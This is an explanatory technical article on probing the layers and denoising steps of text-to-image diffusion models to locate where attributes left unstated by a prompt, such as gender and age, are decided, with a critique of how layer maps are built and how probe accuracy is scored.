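# Probing diffusion-model layers to find where underspecified visual attributes are decided

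## What a text-to-image model must choose when the prompt is silent

A text-to-image model is a program that makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. The widely used Stable Diffusion and FLUX.1 are diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it step by step until a picture remains. The noise varies between runs, but reusing the same number, called the seed, reproduces it. Running the prompt "a photo of a person" with five different seeds gives five different people, perhaps an old man in a winter coat, then a young woman at a desk. The prompt doesn't mention a coat, desk, age or gender. Researchers have tried to find out where in the network, and at what stage of the run, such details are decided. One method records the network's internal numbers during the run and trains a small classifier to predict from them what the finished picture will show.

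Almost any prompt leaves gaps of this kind. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022), in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks*, borrowed the linguists' term "underspecification" for them, and argued that a description of reasonable length has to omit a great deal of what a picture shows. People rarely write down where the light comes from, what the surface of a carpet looks like or whether the people in the scene wear clothes. "A monkey cutting a cake" implies a knife, or something that does the work of one, and the phrase never names it. Text can stay silent on such points and a picture mostly can't. (Sometimes it can: a figure seen from behind may leave gender open, and Hutchinson and colleagues discuss deliberately ambiguous pictures as one strategy.)

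An underspecified prompt leaves open an attribute that the image must show. The implicit choice is the value that attribute takes in the finished image. "Choice" here means only that the prompt allowed several values and the image shows one of them, not that the network deliberates.

Many of these choices don't matter to anyone. *Attention, May I Have Your Decision?* (Zaleska, Popek and colleagues, 2026) starts with "a photo of flowers", which leaves colour, shape and background open, and also examines the pose of a dog. Its other examples matter more. Prompts for professional roles such as "doctor" tend to produce men, and "a photo of the USA president", run on the larger model SDXL, typically produces Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) adds the example of a wedding cake that may always come out tall, tiered and white, and calls any attribute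 that the prompt does not imply an "attribute hallucination". That definition seems too broad, because a cake has to have some colour, so every picture from the prompt "a cake" would contain a hallucination. A better objection is that the model repeats one value run after run when the prompt allows many.

### From noise to picture

Stable Diffusion follows the design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). A neural network called the text encoder turns the prompt into a list of vectors, one for each token (a word or part of a word). The program then draws the initial noise $z_T$, a grid of independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. This grid is smaller than the picture because the process runs in the compressed, or latent, space of an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained to compress images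 and restore them. At each step, the denoiser takes the noisy latent, the step number and the prompt's vectors, and the program uses its output to compute a slightly cleaner latent. After many steps, the autoencoder's decoder converts the last latent $z_0$ into pixels in a single pass.

To train the denoiser, one takes the latent $z_0$ of a real image and mixes in noise $\epsilon$:

$$z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \sigma_t \epsilon$$

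The numbers $\alpha_t$ and $\sigma_t$ set how much picture and how much noise the mixture contains at step $t$. Training adjusts the network's weights until its guess at the noise, $\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)$, comes close to the noise that went in, where $c$ stands for the prompt's vectors. Rearranging the mixture then gives an estimate of the finished latent at any point of a run:

$$\hat z_{0|t} = \frac{z_t - \sigma_t\,\epsilon_\theta(z_t, t, c)}{\alpha_t}$$

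Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, decode this estimate partway through generation, to see how much a viewer could make out so far. In their examples from step 6 of 28 in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, the details in question are still blurred or not yet visible. Whether the network's activations already carry information about those details is a separate matter, and the one that probing addresses. (An activation is what one layer outputs at one denoising step for one image.)

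Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 use a variant of diffusion called rectified flow. *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes it as learning a velocity. Training draws a straight line from a noise sample to a real image, and the network learns the direction of travel at each point on the line. The model then generates a picture by starting from noise and following the predicted velocities in small steps. This changes little for recording activations, because one network still runs repeatedly on a latent that becomes less noisy. Some papers number the steps from the noisy end and others from the clean end, so "early" here always means noisy.

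Samplers usually add classifier-free guidance, a way of making the picture follow the prompt more closely. During training the prompt randomly drops out, so that one network learns to denoise both with a prompt and without. At generation time the sampler runs the network in both modes at each step and combines the two predictions, as *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) proposed. With $f_c$ for the prediction that uses the prompt, $f_\varnothing$ for the one that does not, and $s$ for the guidance scale, the combination is

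$$\tilde f = f_\varnothing + s\,(f_c - f_\varnothing)$$

A guidance scale $s$ of 1 gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and larger values exaggerate the difference the prompt makes. The prompt "a photo of a person" doesn't specify a gender, but if the word "person" shifts the prediction even slightly towards men, a large $s$ multiplies that shift too.

### Inside the denoiser

The earlier Stable Diffusion models and SDXL use a U-Net as the denoiser. Its down blocks shrink the latent grid in stages, the mid-block works on the smallest grid, and the up blocks enlarge it again. Shortcuts connect down blocks to up blocks of the same size, so some information can bypass the mid-block. Researchers have still long used the mid-block, which they call h-space, to read and edit meaning. According to the textbook *Generative Models* (2026), Stable Diffusion 1 adds the step number inside the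 convolutional blocks and brings in the prompt through attention. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) places the attention layers at three of the grid's resolutions.

Attention is the operation by which one set of vectors takes in information from another set, or from itself. In all its forms here it is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

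Each row of $Q$ is a query for a position that receives information. The rows of $K$ and $V$ are the keys and values for the positions that supply it. The product $QK^\top$ gives a score for each pair of query and key, and dividing by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a workable range. The softmax turns each row of scores into weights that add up to one, and the output for each query is the weighted average of the values. Learned matrices produce $Q$, $K$ and $V$. For cross-attention, Rombach and colleagues write $Q = W_Q\,\varphi(z_t)$, $K = W_K\,\tau(y)$ and $V = W_V\,\tau(y)$, where $\varphi(z_t)$ holds the image vectors inside the U-Net and $\tau(y)$ is the encoded prompt. Other kinds of attention differ only in what replaces $\varphi(z_t)$ and $\tau(y)$.

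| Operation | Queries from | Keys and values from | Vectors it updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-attention | image positions | image positions | image |
| Cross-attention | image positions | prompt tokens | image |
| Joint attention | image positions and prompt tokens | image positions and prompt tokens | image and prompt |

A U-Net such as Stable Diffusion's alternates self-attention and cross-attention. If one patch of the latent is tending towards long hair and another towards a beard, self-attention lets the two patches affect each other directly. Cross-attention adds information from the words of the prompt, such as "person".

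A diffusion transformer cuts the latent into patches, treats each patch as a token and passes the whole sequence (about 1,024 tokens in common high-resolution models, according to Yamamoto and colleagues) through a stack of similar blocks. The blocks are equally wide rather than arranged in an hourglass shape, so there is no obvious counterpart to the mid-block. Some diffusion transformers keep self-attention and cross-attention in separate layers. SANA, one of the models that Zaleska and colleagues examine, has one layer of each type in each of its 20 blocks. Multimodal diffusion transformers use joint attention instead. Stable Diffusion 3 uses dual-stream blocks throughout, which give image and text tokens separate weights but combine them in the attention operation. FLUX.1 starts with dual-stream blocks and then switches to single-stream blocks, which process all tokens with shared weights.

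In a U-Net, the prompt's vectors stay the same from layer to layer, and only the image side changes. Chen and colleagues point out that under joint attention the text tokens change too, and can carry information from the image back to it in a later block, which matters when looking for the origin of a choice. The meaning of "layer" also varies between papers. Chen and colleagues use it for a whole transformer block, while most of Zaleska and colleagues' results concern single attention layers, of which SDXL has 70 of each type.

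### One run and many runs

Some samplers add fresh noise at every step, so the finished image depends on all of those draws. *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models* (2020) introduced the best-known deterministic sampler, DDIM, which always produces the same picture from the same initial noise if the prompt and settings stay the same. It also found that DDIM runs from the same initial noise end in pictures with similar high-level features even when the number of steps differs, unlike runs with the older stochastic sampler.

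With a deterministic sampler, then, the image is a function $G(p, z)$ of the prompt $p$ and the initial noise $z$, for fixed weights and settings. Suppose an attribute has options $a_1, \dots, a_K$. Each possible $z$ leads to one of them, so the prompt divides the space of noises into regions:

$$R_k(p) = \{\, z : G(p,z) \text{ shows } a_k \,\}$$

In a single run, the region the noise lands in determines the outcome. Over many runs, the frequency of $a_k$ is the probability that a random draw lands in $R_k(p)$. The draws come from the same distribution for every prompt, so if "doctor" produces men more often than "nurse" does, the difference must come from the regions. The weights, the prompt and settings such as the guidance scale determine those regions.

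The noise's effect on a single run is easy to demonstrate. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes that a lion and a cat generated from the same seed often share pose and colour gradients, so part of what the noise determines carries over between prompts. Some draws also suit a prompt better than others. *Anchoring and Steering Diffusion* (2026) reports that some initial noises produce images that match the prompt even under weak guidance, while others produce images that drift from it under strong guidance.

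To measure how often a model chooses each option, Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, removed the attributes from captions to get prompts such as "The dog plays in the grass". They generated many images for each prompt and used a vision-language model to score which colours, breeds and positions appeared. Their summary score is higher when the options of an attribute appear more evenly. On their in-house model, the score fell from 0.839 to 0.802 as the guidance scale rose from 2 to 7.5, which is consistent with the worry about exaggerated associations. They also trained a version of that model on a public image collection and found that an attribute's dominance in the generated images correlated at 0.85 with its dominance in the training images. One exception was flying birds, which are fairly common in the training images but which the model seldom produced unless the prompt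 asked for them. The benchmark excludes people, so these results don't cover gender or race.

Asking where an attribute is decided can therefore mean asking about one run (what turned this noise into a woman?) or about the proportions across runs (why do six runs in ten give a woman?), and the answers may lie in different places. Zaleska and colleagues argue that an underspecified prompt contains no token for the attribute, so the decision must come from the initial noise. For one prompt and a deterministic sampler, this is true almost by definition, because nothing else differs between runs. But it fails to explain the proportions, because a word can make an option more likely without naming it. In *Stable Diffusion Exposed*, Wu, Nakashima and Garcia (2023) replaced "person" in captions with "woman" or "man". Before denoising began, the encoded "person" captions were closer to the "man"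 versions (a cosine similarity of 0.931 in Stable Diffusion 1.4) than to the "woman" versions (0.909).

A probe can miss a layer that affects how often the model draws a man. Suppose a layer adds the same vector to the activations in every run of a prompt, pushing each image towards "man". This could greatly change the proportion of men, but a classifier trained to separate the runs that produce men from the other runs of that prompt can't detect it, because adding a constant vector to all the activations leaves the two groups exactly as easy to separate.

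### Readable, fixed and controlled

Even for a single run, asking where an attribute is decided combines three questions that need different evidence: where it can be read, where it can be changed, and when it becomes fixed. Suppose, by analogy, that a freight train leaves a yard for one of two ports, with a card on its last wagon naming the port. The destination can be read in the yard, but swapping the card would not reroute the train. Some miles on, a signaller can change the destination by switching the rails at a junction before the train arrives. Once the whole train has cleared the last junction, no signaller can change its destination, so the destination becomes fixed long after it could first be read.

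To test whether a choice is readable inside an image model, researchers train a probe, a small model that predicts an attribute of the finished image from one layer's activations at one denoising step. The probe is usually a linear classifier. If it predicts well on images it was not trained on, the choice is readable at that layer and step. Low accuracy is less conclusive. Yamamoto and colleagues, who use a language model as the reader instead of a linear classifier, caution that the information may be absent or the reader may have failed to extract it.

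A choice is fixed by a given step if later changes to the prompt or the noise no longer alter it. The definition refers to later changes because, under a deterministic sampler, the prompt and initial noise already determine the whole picture before the first step. Görgün, Sammani and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Concept Dynamics in Diffusion Models via Prompt-Conditioned Interventions*, test when choices become fixed by switching prompts mid-run. They start with "a realistic photo of a person", change to "a realistic photo of an old person" at a chosen step, let the run finish, and have a vision-language model check whether the person looks old. Repeating this over many seeds and switching points gives the probability of a successful change at each step. They first replace any initial noise that would have produced an old person without the switch, since those runs would be wrongly counted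 as successes. When the switch stops working, age is fixed against that change of wording, though a stronger intervention on the activations themselves might still alter it.

To test whether a component controls a choice, researchers change the component and see whether the choice changes. Steering adds a fixed vector to a layer's activations during generation. Activation patching copies activations from another run. For example, Yamamoto and colleagues generate a red door and a blue door from the same noise, replace the outputs of selected components in one run with those from the other, and check whether the door changes colour. Chen and colleagues do something similar with one whole transformer block at a time, but their score measures how closely the whole image matches the other one, so changes in background count as well as changes in gender. Prompt injection gives one layer a different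 prompt from the rest.

A positive result from any of these interventions shows that the component can alter the choice, but not that it determined the choice in the unmodified run. A large enough intervention can change an attribute through a route that the network does not normally use.

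## How a layer map is built

A layer map is a table or plot with one row for each layer of the denoiser and one column for each denoising step. Each cell gives a separability score, which measures how well a probe can use that layer's activations at that step to distinguish the possible outcomes. In June 2026, at the computer-vision conference CVPR, Zaleska and colleagues presented a procedure for making these maps. The procedure records data during the model's runs without altering them and does all its analysis afterwards.

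Take gender as the attribute, with the options $\mathcal{A} = \{\text{male}, \text{female}\}$. The researcher generates $N$ images from general prompts, which name a subject and leave the attribute out. For image $i$, layer $l$ and step $t$, the vector $H^{(i)}_{l,t}$ is the layer's activations averaged over all image positions. A classifier $\Phi$ from outside the diffusion model then assigns each finished image $x^{(i)}$ a label, $y^{(i)} = \Phi(x^{(i)})$. Finally, a probe $f_{l,t}$ learns to predict $y^{(i)}$ from $H^{(i)}_{l,t}$. In pseudocode:

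```
for i = 1 to N:
    pick a general prompt p and draw new noise z
    run the sampler on p and z, and at each layer l and step t
        H[l,t,i] = mean of layer l's activations over positions
    y[i] = classifier(finished image)

for each layer l:
    for each step t:
        f[l,t] = logistic regression from H[l,t,:] to y
        map[l,t] = accuracy of f[l,t]
    score[l] = mean of map[l,t] over all steps

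sort the layers by score
```

Each image has one label, which all of its activation vectors share. The probe for the first step therefore uses activations from a latent that is almost pure noise to predict a label taken from the finished image, dozens of steps later. Each cell in the map has its own probe, so the map can register gender even if the network represents it in different channels at early and late steps.

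### Prompts and labels

The general prompts for people include "a face of a person", "studio photo of a person" and "portrait of a person indoors". Eight of the eleven examples that Zaleska and colleagues list describe a face, a portrait or a headshot. The resulting map therefore mostly shows how the network handles people seen close up, and it might be different for a small figure in a street scene.

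Using several prompts gives more varied images, but it also lets a probe predict the attribute partly from the prompt. Suppose "professional photo of a person" produces men in 80% of runs and "a face of a person" in 40%, with the same number of runs for each prompt. Always predicting "man" would be right 60% of the time. A probe that only identified the prompt could reach 70% without detecting anything about the individual run. This can't happen with a single prompt, because every run has the same words. Subtracting each prompt's average activation vector before fitting the probe would remove most of this advantage.

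Using one general prompt for every image keeps the text identical across runs, so a probe can't use it to predict the outcome. A simpler design would generate half the images from "a photo of a man" and half from "a photo of a woman", and use the word in the prompt as the label. Some steering methods work roughly this way. *CASteer*, which aims to remove chosen concepts from a model's pictures, computes its vectors by averaging activations from images generated for each target concept. But cross-attention feeds the prompt's tokens into the image at many layers, so a probe trained on these labels could score well by detecting traces of the word "woman". The map would then show where the network takes in a stated attribute, rather than where it decides an unstated one.

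Labelling the finished image also records what the model drew, which may differ from what the prompt specified. The classifier can still make mistakes, and because the same label is used for every layer and step, a mistake affects the whole map. Zaleska and colleagues suggest a classifier based on CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions. It can compare a picture with a short description of each option and choose the closest match.

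This design has a problem when the model rarely produces one of the options. Most of the people that Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated in these experiments were adults, which Zaleska and colleagues define as ages 20 to 59. If, for illustration, 2% of 3,000 images showed old people, the probe would have 60 examples of old people to learn from, while an activation vector in this model has between 320 and 1,280 entries. With so few examples and so many entries, a linear boundary can usually separate 60 old faces from 60 young ones perfectly in the training data, even if the layer contains no information about age.

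Zaleska and colleagues dealt with the shortage by adding prompts that hint at the missing outcome, such as "a person with gray hair". These prompts don't contain the word "old", but grey hair strongly suggests it, and cross-attention can carry that hint to the image just as it would carry "old". If most of the old faces come from the added prompts and most of the young ones from the original set, a probe can separate the two groups by their prompts' wording. The age map then mixes an implicit choice with the response to a stated attribute, and the accuracy scores don't show how much of each it contains.

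The gender map is cleaner evidence about unstated attributes, because the model produces enough men and women without such hints. For age, one could avoid the hints by keeping the general prompts and generating more images, but only about 2% of those images show old faces, so collecting 1,500 would take 75,000 images. A check that takes less compute would use only the grey-haired runs, so that the hint is the same for old and younger faces, and test whether a probe can still predict which runs end in an old face.

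### A layer's own output or the running sum

Recording activations "after self-attention" can mean two things. A transformer block inside Stable Diffusion's U-Net keeps a running sum, often called the residual stream, and each layer in the block adds its output to it. With $r_0$ for the sum that enters the block, $a$ for the self-attention output and $c$ for the cross-attention output, the first two additions are

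$$r_1 = r_0 + a, \qquad r_2 = r_1 + c.$$

The paper places its probes "right after self-attention layers", which could mean that they read $a$, the self-attention module's own output, or $r_1$, the running sum after it. The paper doesn't specify which, but the probes most likely read $a$.

The names of the layers are one reason to think so. The supplement by Zaleska and colleagues lists its selected layers under names ending in "attn1", which is the name for the self-attention module in diffusers, a widely used library for these models. In a copy of the library's code on Hugging Face, the block computes the output of attn1, then adds it to the running sum in a separate line. Researchers usually record activations with a hook, a small function that runs whenever a chosen module does and receives its output. For example, *Attribute Vector Steering in Stable Diffusion*, by sidhantls, uses hooks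 to record the cross-attention modules of SDXL. An ordinary hook on attn1 would receive $a$ before the addition.

Zaleska and colleagues found that probes after self-attention were substantially more accurate than probes after cross-attention, which also suggests that the probes read $a$ and $c$ separately. If they read running sums, the gap would be odd, because $r_2$ is $r_1$ plus the cross-attention output, and that output would have to obscure information already in $r_1$. The gap is easier to explain if the probes read $a$ and $c$ separately. The values that cross-attention averages come from the prompt's tokens, so they are the same in every run of a given prompt at a given layer. Only the attention weights can make $c$ differ between a run that ends in a man and one that ends in a woman.

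A probe on the running sum $r_1$ could succeed even if the self-attention layer added nothing useful, because the sum can carry information forward from earlier layers. A high score on $a$ shows that the layer's own contribution differs between the outcomes, but the difference may have begun in an earlier layer, since self-attention takes its input from the running sum.

The choice between the module's output $a$ and the running sum $r_1 = r_0 + a$ matters less for steering than for probing, because adding a vector $v$ to either one gives $r_0 + a + v$. But the steering direction comes from the probes, and a probe on $a$ may find a different direction from one on $r_1$.

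For FLUX.1, Zaleska and colleagues instead evaluate whole dual-stream and single-stream blocks, steering the image part of each block's output. That output is normally the running sum of contributions from the block and those before it, so a late block's high score may reflect earlier blocks' contributions. The scores are therefore not directly comparable with those of single attention modules in Stable Diffusion.

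With classifier-free guidance, the researcher must also choose which of the two passes at each step to record. The guide by sidhantls keeps activations from the pass with the prompt. Zaleska and colleagues apply their steering vectors only to that pass, which suggests they recorded it too.

### Averaging over positions

A layer outputs a vector for every position in the image. In Zaleska and colleagues' example, the output has shape 1,024 by 640, meaning 1,024 positions with 640 numbers (channels) at each. This matches the second level of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 U-Net. Ferrotorch's *sd v1 5 unet* lists channel widths of 320, 640, 1,280 and 1,280 for the model's successive levels. A configuration file for an earlier version on Hugging Face lists the same widths and a latent grid of 64 by 64, which the first halving reduces to 32 by 32, or 1,024 positions.

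For 3,000 images, Zaleska and colleagues put the raw activations of one such layer at about 183 GB and the averaged ones at about 0.2 GB. They don't show the calculation, but 50 denoising steps and 2 bytes per number would explain both figures:

$$3{,}000 \times 50 \times 1{,}024 \times 640 \times 2 \approx 196.6 \text{ billion bytes}$$

That is 183 GB if a gigabyte means $2^{30}$ bytes. Dropping the factor of 1,024 gives 192 million bytes, or about 0.2 GB. The step count and the number format are inferences. Twenty-five steps at 4 bytes per number would give the same total, but the supplement reports a tenfold speedup from using only five steps, which makes 50 more likely.

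Under the same assumptions, storage varies considerably across the U-Net's 16 self-attention layers. Each size below is for one layer, in gigabytes of one billion bytes.

| Grid | Positions × channels | Self-attention layers | Raw | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 4,096 × 320 | 5 | 393 GB | 0.10 GB |
| 32 × 32 | 1,024 × 640 | 5 | 197 GB | 0.19 GB |
| 16 × 16 | 256 × 1,280 | 5 | 98 GB | 0.38 GB |
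| 8 × 8 (mid-block) | 64 × 1,280 | 1 | 25 GB | 0.38 GB |

Data from all 16 layers would take about 3.5 terabytes raw and under 4 GB averaged. Zaleska and colleagues call the raw dataset infeasible, but it looks manageable for the mid-block alone, and a probe for one step needs only a fiftieth of a layer's data. The number of training examples is a bigger obstacle. If every position counts as a separate example, each probe at the 32 by 32 level gets about three million examples instead of 3,000.

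Averaging discards the layout. For a linear probe, the effect is easy to write down. With $h_p$ for the activation vector at position $p$, $P$ for the number of positions, and $w$ and $b$ for the probe's weights and offset,

$$w \cdot \left(\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p} h_p\right) + b = \frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}\left(w \cdot h_p + b\right).$$

The probe scores every position with the same weights and takes the mean, so it can't give the area around the mouth more weight than the wall behind the person. It also can't distinguish two runs that contain the same vectors in different places, such as a dog facing left and its mirror image, unless the channels carry some information about position. A low score from an averaged probe may therefore mean that the layer represents the attribute through the spatial arrangement of its vectors. This is more likely to affect a map for pose than a map for gender.

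Averaging also has the advantage of suppressing random variation. Suppose the two outcomes differ by $\delta$ at a third of the 1,024 positions, and each position has independent noise of size $\sigma$. Averaging reduces the difference to $\delta/3$ and the noise to $\sigma/32$, so the signal-to-noise ratio is about eleven times that of a single relevant position. The gain is smaller in real images because neighbouring positions are not independent.

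Zaleska and colleagues also tried sampling 10 random patches from each activation instead of averaging. They compared how well the resulting vectors worked for steering, but did not report the accuracy of the patch probes. They measured steering by Fairness Discrepancy (FD), the distance between the attribute frequencies in the generated images and a target distribution. FD was 0.136 with random patches and 0.094 with averaging. They don't name the attribute, but 0.094 is close to their other results for gender. If the target is an even split between men and women, an FD of 0.094 for a single prompt corresponds to a split of about 57 to 43, and 0.136 to about 60 to 40. Random patches also changed the images slightly more, with a similarity to the originals of 0.864, compared with 0.879 for averaging.

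The test supports averaging as a practical choice, but it provides little evidence about whether the lost layout matters. Ten patches are about 1% of the positions at the 32 by 32 level, and some will fall on background, where the label "woman" describes nothing in the patch. Random sampling also discards where each patch came from. Averaging each quarter of the grid separately and giving the probe all four vectors would test the effect of layout more directly and need only four times the storage.

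### Fitting the probes and ranking the layers

Before fitting, Zaleska and colleagues standardise the features: for each channel they subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation. Otherwise a channel with naturally large values could dominate one that varies little but carries the attribute. Logistic regression then takes a weighted sum of the standardised vector $\tilde H_{l,t}$ and converts it into a probability:

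$$P(y = \text{female} \mid H_{l,t}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot \tilde H_{l,t} + b)}}$$

The probe predicts "female" when the probability exceeds one half. Fitting adjusts $w$ and $b$ for up to 1,000 iterations to match the probabilities to the labels as closely as possible. The weights, rescaled to undo the standardisation, also serve as the steering vectors.

The probes are binary, although the general notation allows any number of options. For people, the pairs are woman and man, young and old, and white against each of black, Indian and Asian. A map for white against black doesn't show how well the same layer separates black from Asian. For the prompt about the US president, Zaleska and colleagues instead set Barack Obama against all the other presidents the model drew. A layer can do well on that test by representing something specific to Obama, even if it barely distinguishes the other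 presidents from one another.

Fitting the probes is less demanding than storing raw activations. With 16 self-attention layers and 50 steps, one binary attribute needs 800 probes, and including the cross-attention layers doubles that. Zaleska and colleagues report that probing took about 14 minutes on a 288-core CPU. That is about 67 core-hours, or a little over eight hours on an eight-core desktop if the work divides evenly. Generating the 3,000 images takes additional time. They also obtained almost the same steering performance for gender, an FD of 0.08, from a single vector derived from five steps, which made the process ten times faster. This shortcut is enough for steering the model, but it can't show how separability changes over the whole run.

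To rank layers, Zaleska and colleagues reduce each row of the map to one number, the layer's mean accuracy over all steps. A layer that separates the outcomes sharply for a few steps can therefore rank below one that does moderately well throughout. Their formal definition uses accuracy on the training set, but their plot of mean accuracies uses a test set. The number of layers to keep is a judgement. They kept between two and four that stood out in Stable Diffusion 1.5, six of 20 in SANA and 20 of 70 in SDXL.

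The abstract on the conference's website gives the aim as finding layers "causally responsible" for the decisions. The published version refers instead to the layers with the "highest attribute separability", which is more accurate because the procedure up to this point doesn't change any activations.

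## How separability is measured and what a score means

Layers are ranked by accuracy, the share of images whose label the probe predicts correctly. The same accuracy can describe a good probe or a nearly useless one, depending on how often each label occurs.

### Accuracy when one outcome is rare

Suppose a researcher tests a gender probe on 600 images, of which 540 show men and 60 show women. The probe is right about 530 of the men and 22 of the women, so its accuracy is 552 out of 600, or 92%. But a rule that ignores the activations and always answers "man" reaches 90%. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by computing the share of correct answers within each group and then averaging the two:

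$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{530}{540} + \frac{22}{60}\right) = \frac{1}{2}\,(0.981 + 0.367) \approx 0.67$$

Always answering "man" gets 50% on this measure. The probe has found something, but it misses nearly two thirds of the women.

A nine-to-one split is realistic. Zaleska and colleagues report a Fairness Discrepancy of 0.564 for gender in the unmodified Stable Diffusion 1.5, which for a single prompt and an even target means a split of about 90 to 10. They don't give the split in the images used for their probes, so readers can't tell how accurate it would be to always guess the same gender. They begin steering at step 15 because the probes clearly beat "a random guess" by then, but that baseline could be 50% or much higher.

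The area under the ROC curve (AUC) does not depend on a cut-off. It is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen woman a higher "female" score than a randomly chosen man, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ordering. The example has 60 × 540 = 32,400 such pairs. The 38 missed women all score below the 10 misjudged men, so those 380 pairs are in the wrong order. The 22 × 530 = 11,660 pairs of correctly judged women and men are in the right order. The remaining pairs could go either way, so the AUC could be anywhere between 0.36 and 0.99. If it were 0.99, the activations would separate men from women very well, and the probe would have missed the women only because its cut-off was too high, as often happens with logistic regression on unbalanced data. AUC also suits steering better than accuracy does, because steering uses the probe's weights $w$ but not the offset $b$, which sets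 the cut-off.

Accuracy and AUC both stop rising once the groups barely overlap. The margin keeps going. For image $i$, with $s_i = +1$ for a woman and $-1$ for a man, it is the signed distance from the probe's boundary:

$$m_i = \frac{s_i\,(w \cdot H_i + b)}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

A positive margin means a correct answer, and a large one means the image lies far from the boundary. Margins come in the units of the layer's activations, so comparing layers requires dividing them by the spread of the scores. Let $d$ be the gap between the two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation within a group. If both groups' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a threshold midway between the two averages gives a balanced accuracy of $F(d/2)$, and the AUC is $F(d/\sqrt{2})$, where $F$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A layer with $d = 2$ has a balanced accuracy of 84%, one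 with $d = 4$ has 97.7%, and one with $d = 6$ has 99.9%. The last two layers look almost the same on a map of accuracies, although $d$ is 50% larger in the second.

### Sampling error and the best of many layers

A score from 600 images also varies by chance. The standard error of the 92% is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.92 \times 0.08}{600}} \approx 0.011,$$

or 1.1 points. The balanced accuracy of 67% is less certain, with a standard error of about 3.1 points, nearly all of it from having only 60 women. For the comparison with always answering "man", it helps that both rules face the same images. The probe gains 22 women and loses 10 men, a net gain of 12 images with a standard error of about 5.7. That is just over two standard errors, which would be modest evidence for a single probe chosen in advance.

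When a researcher picks the best of the hundreds of probes in a layer map, its score tends to overstate its true accuracy. If every probe had a true accuracy of 92% and the sampling errors were independent, the highest score would average about 94% among 16 layers, about 94.6% among SDXL's 70 self-attention layers, and about 95.5% among the 800 cells of a map with 16 layers and 50 steps. In practice the inflation is smaller because the errors are not independent. All the probes are tested on the same images and tend to fail on the same difficult faces. The inflation disappears if the researcher picks the layers on one set of images and reports their scores on another.

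### Training accuracy favours wide layers

Zaleska and colleagues define a layer's score by training accuracy but plot test accuracy, which is measured on images the probe was not trained on. The difference matters mainly because layers vary in their number of channels. Each channel gives the probe one more weight to adjust, and the widest layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5 have four times as many channels as the narrowest.

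A linear probe can score above chance on its training images even when the labels are random. Suppose someone labels 2,400 training images "man" or "woman" at random, then fits a linear probe with $d$ channels to $n$ of them by least squares. The probe's expected accuracy on those $n$ images is roughly $F\!\left(\sqrt{d/(n-d)}\right)$, where $F$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

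| Channels | Grid in Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Training accuracy on coin-flip labels | Accuracy on new images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 320 | 64 × 64 | 65% | 50% |
| 640 | 32 × 32 | 73% | 50% |
| 1,280 | 16 × 16 and mid-block | 86% | 50% |

Logistic regression can separate even randomly labelled points when a layer has enough dimensions. By Cover's theorem, a linear boundary can almost always separate 2,400 such points without error in 1,280 dimensions, but almost never in 640. Zaleska and colleagues used scikit-learn, whose default penalty on large weights would reduce this effect somewhat. But the widest layers are all around the middle of the U-Net, so ranking layers by training accuracy would favour the middle even if no layer carried any information about gender.

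Held-out accuracy removes this bias, but a probe on a wide layer still fits more accidental patterns when images are few, which lowers its accuracy on new images. In a separate experiment, Zaleska and colleagues trained probes to detect whether a prompt had named an attribute. Accuracy fell from 84.2% in training to 68.6% on the test set for "a photo of an older person", and from 73.7% to 56.8% for "a photo of a sad person". For "a younger person" it rose from 82.9% to 88.9%. Overfitting can't explain that rise, which suggests that the test set was small or happened to be easier.

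The score also depends on how the data is split into training and test sets. Positions from the same image share a label and look alike, so a study that treats each position as a separate example has to keep all of an image's positions in the same set. Holding out whole prompts would be stricter, since it tests whether the probe works on wording absent from its training data.

### Control tasks

A related problem arose earlier with language models, where a probe may succeed either because the activations represent a property or because they identify each word and the probe has memorised that word's label. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a control task to distinguish the two. Their probes predicted a word's part of speech, one of 45 categories, from the activations of the language model ELMo. For the control task, they assigned each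 word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it wherever the word occurred, so "cat" might always be a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these random assignments, so a probe can predict them only by identifying words and memorising their labels. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | ELMo layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
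|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

Adding a hidden layer to the probe improved its accuracy on the real task by only a tenth of a point but made it far better at memorising, which favours the linear probes that most layer maps use. A more serious problem for ranking layers is that the order depends on the measure. Layer 1 scores slightly higher than layer 2 on part-of-speech accuracy but much lower on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, and that the probe there uses it as a shortcut.

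*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021), a review of the method, notes that control tasks suit properties of single words and that their extension to whole sentences is unclear. Images pose the same difficulty, because each generated image occurs only once, whereas a word recurs thousands of times in a corpus. If each image gets a random label, a probe learns nothing that applies to new images and must score at chance. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, control probes trained on labels shuffled between sequences averaged between 0.498 and 0.502 on a task where chance is 0.5. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) also permutes the labels, ten times, and averages the results. Shuffling labels can expose an error such as test images leaking into the training set, but on held-out data it otherwise adds little to a comparison with the base rate.

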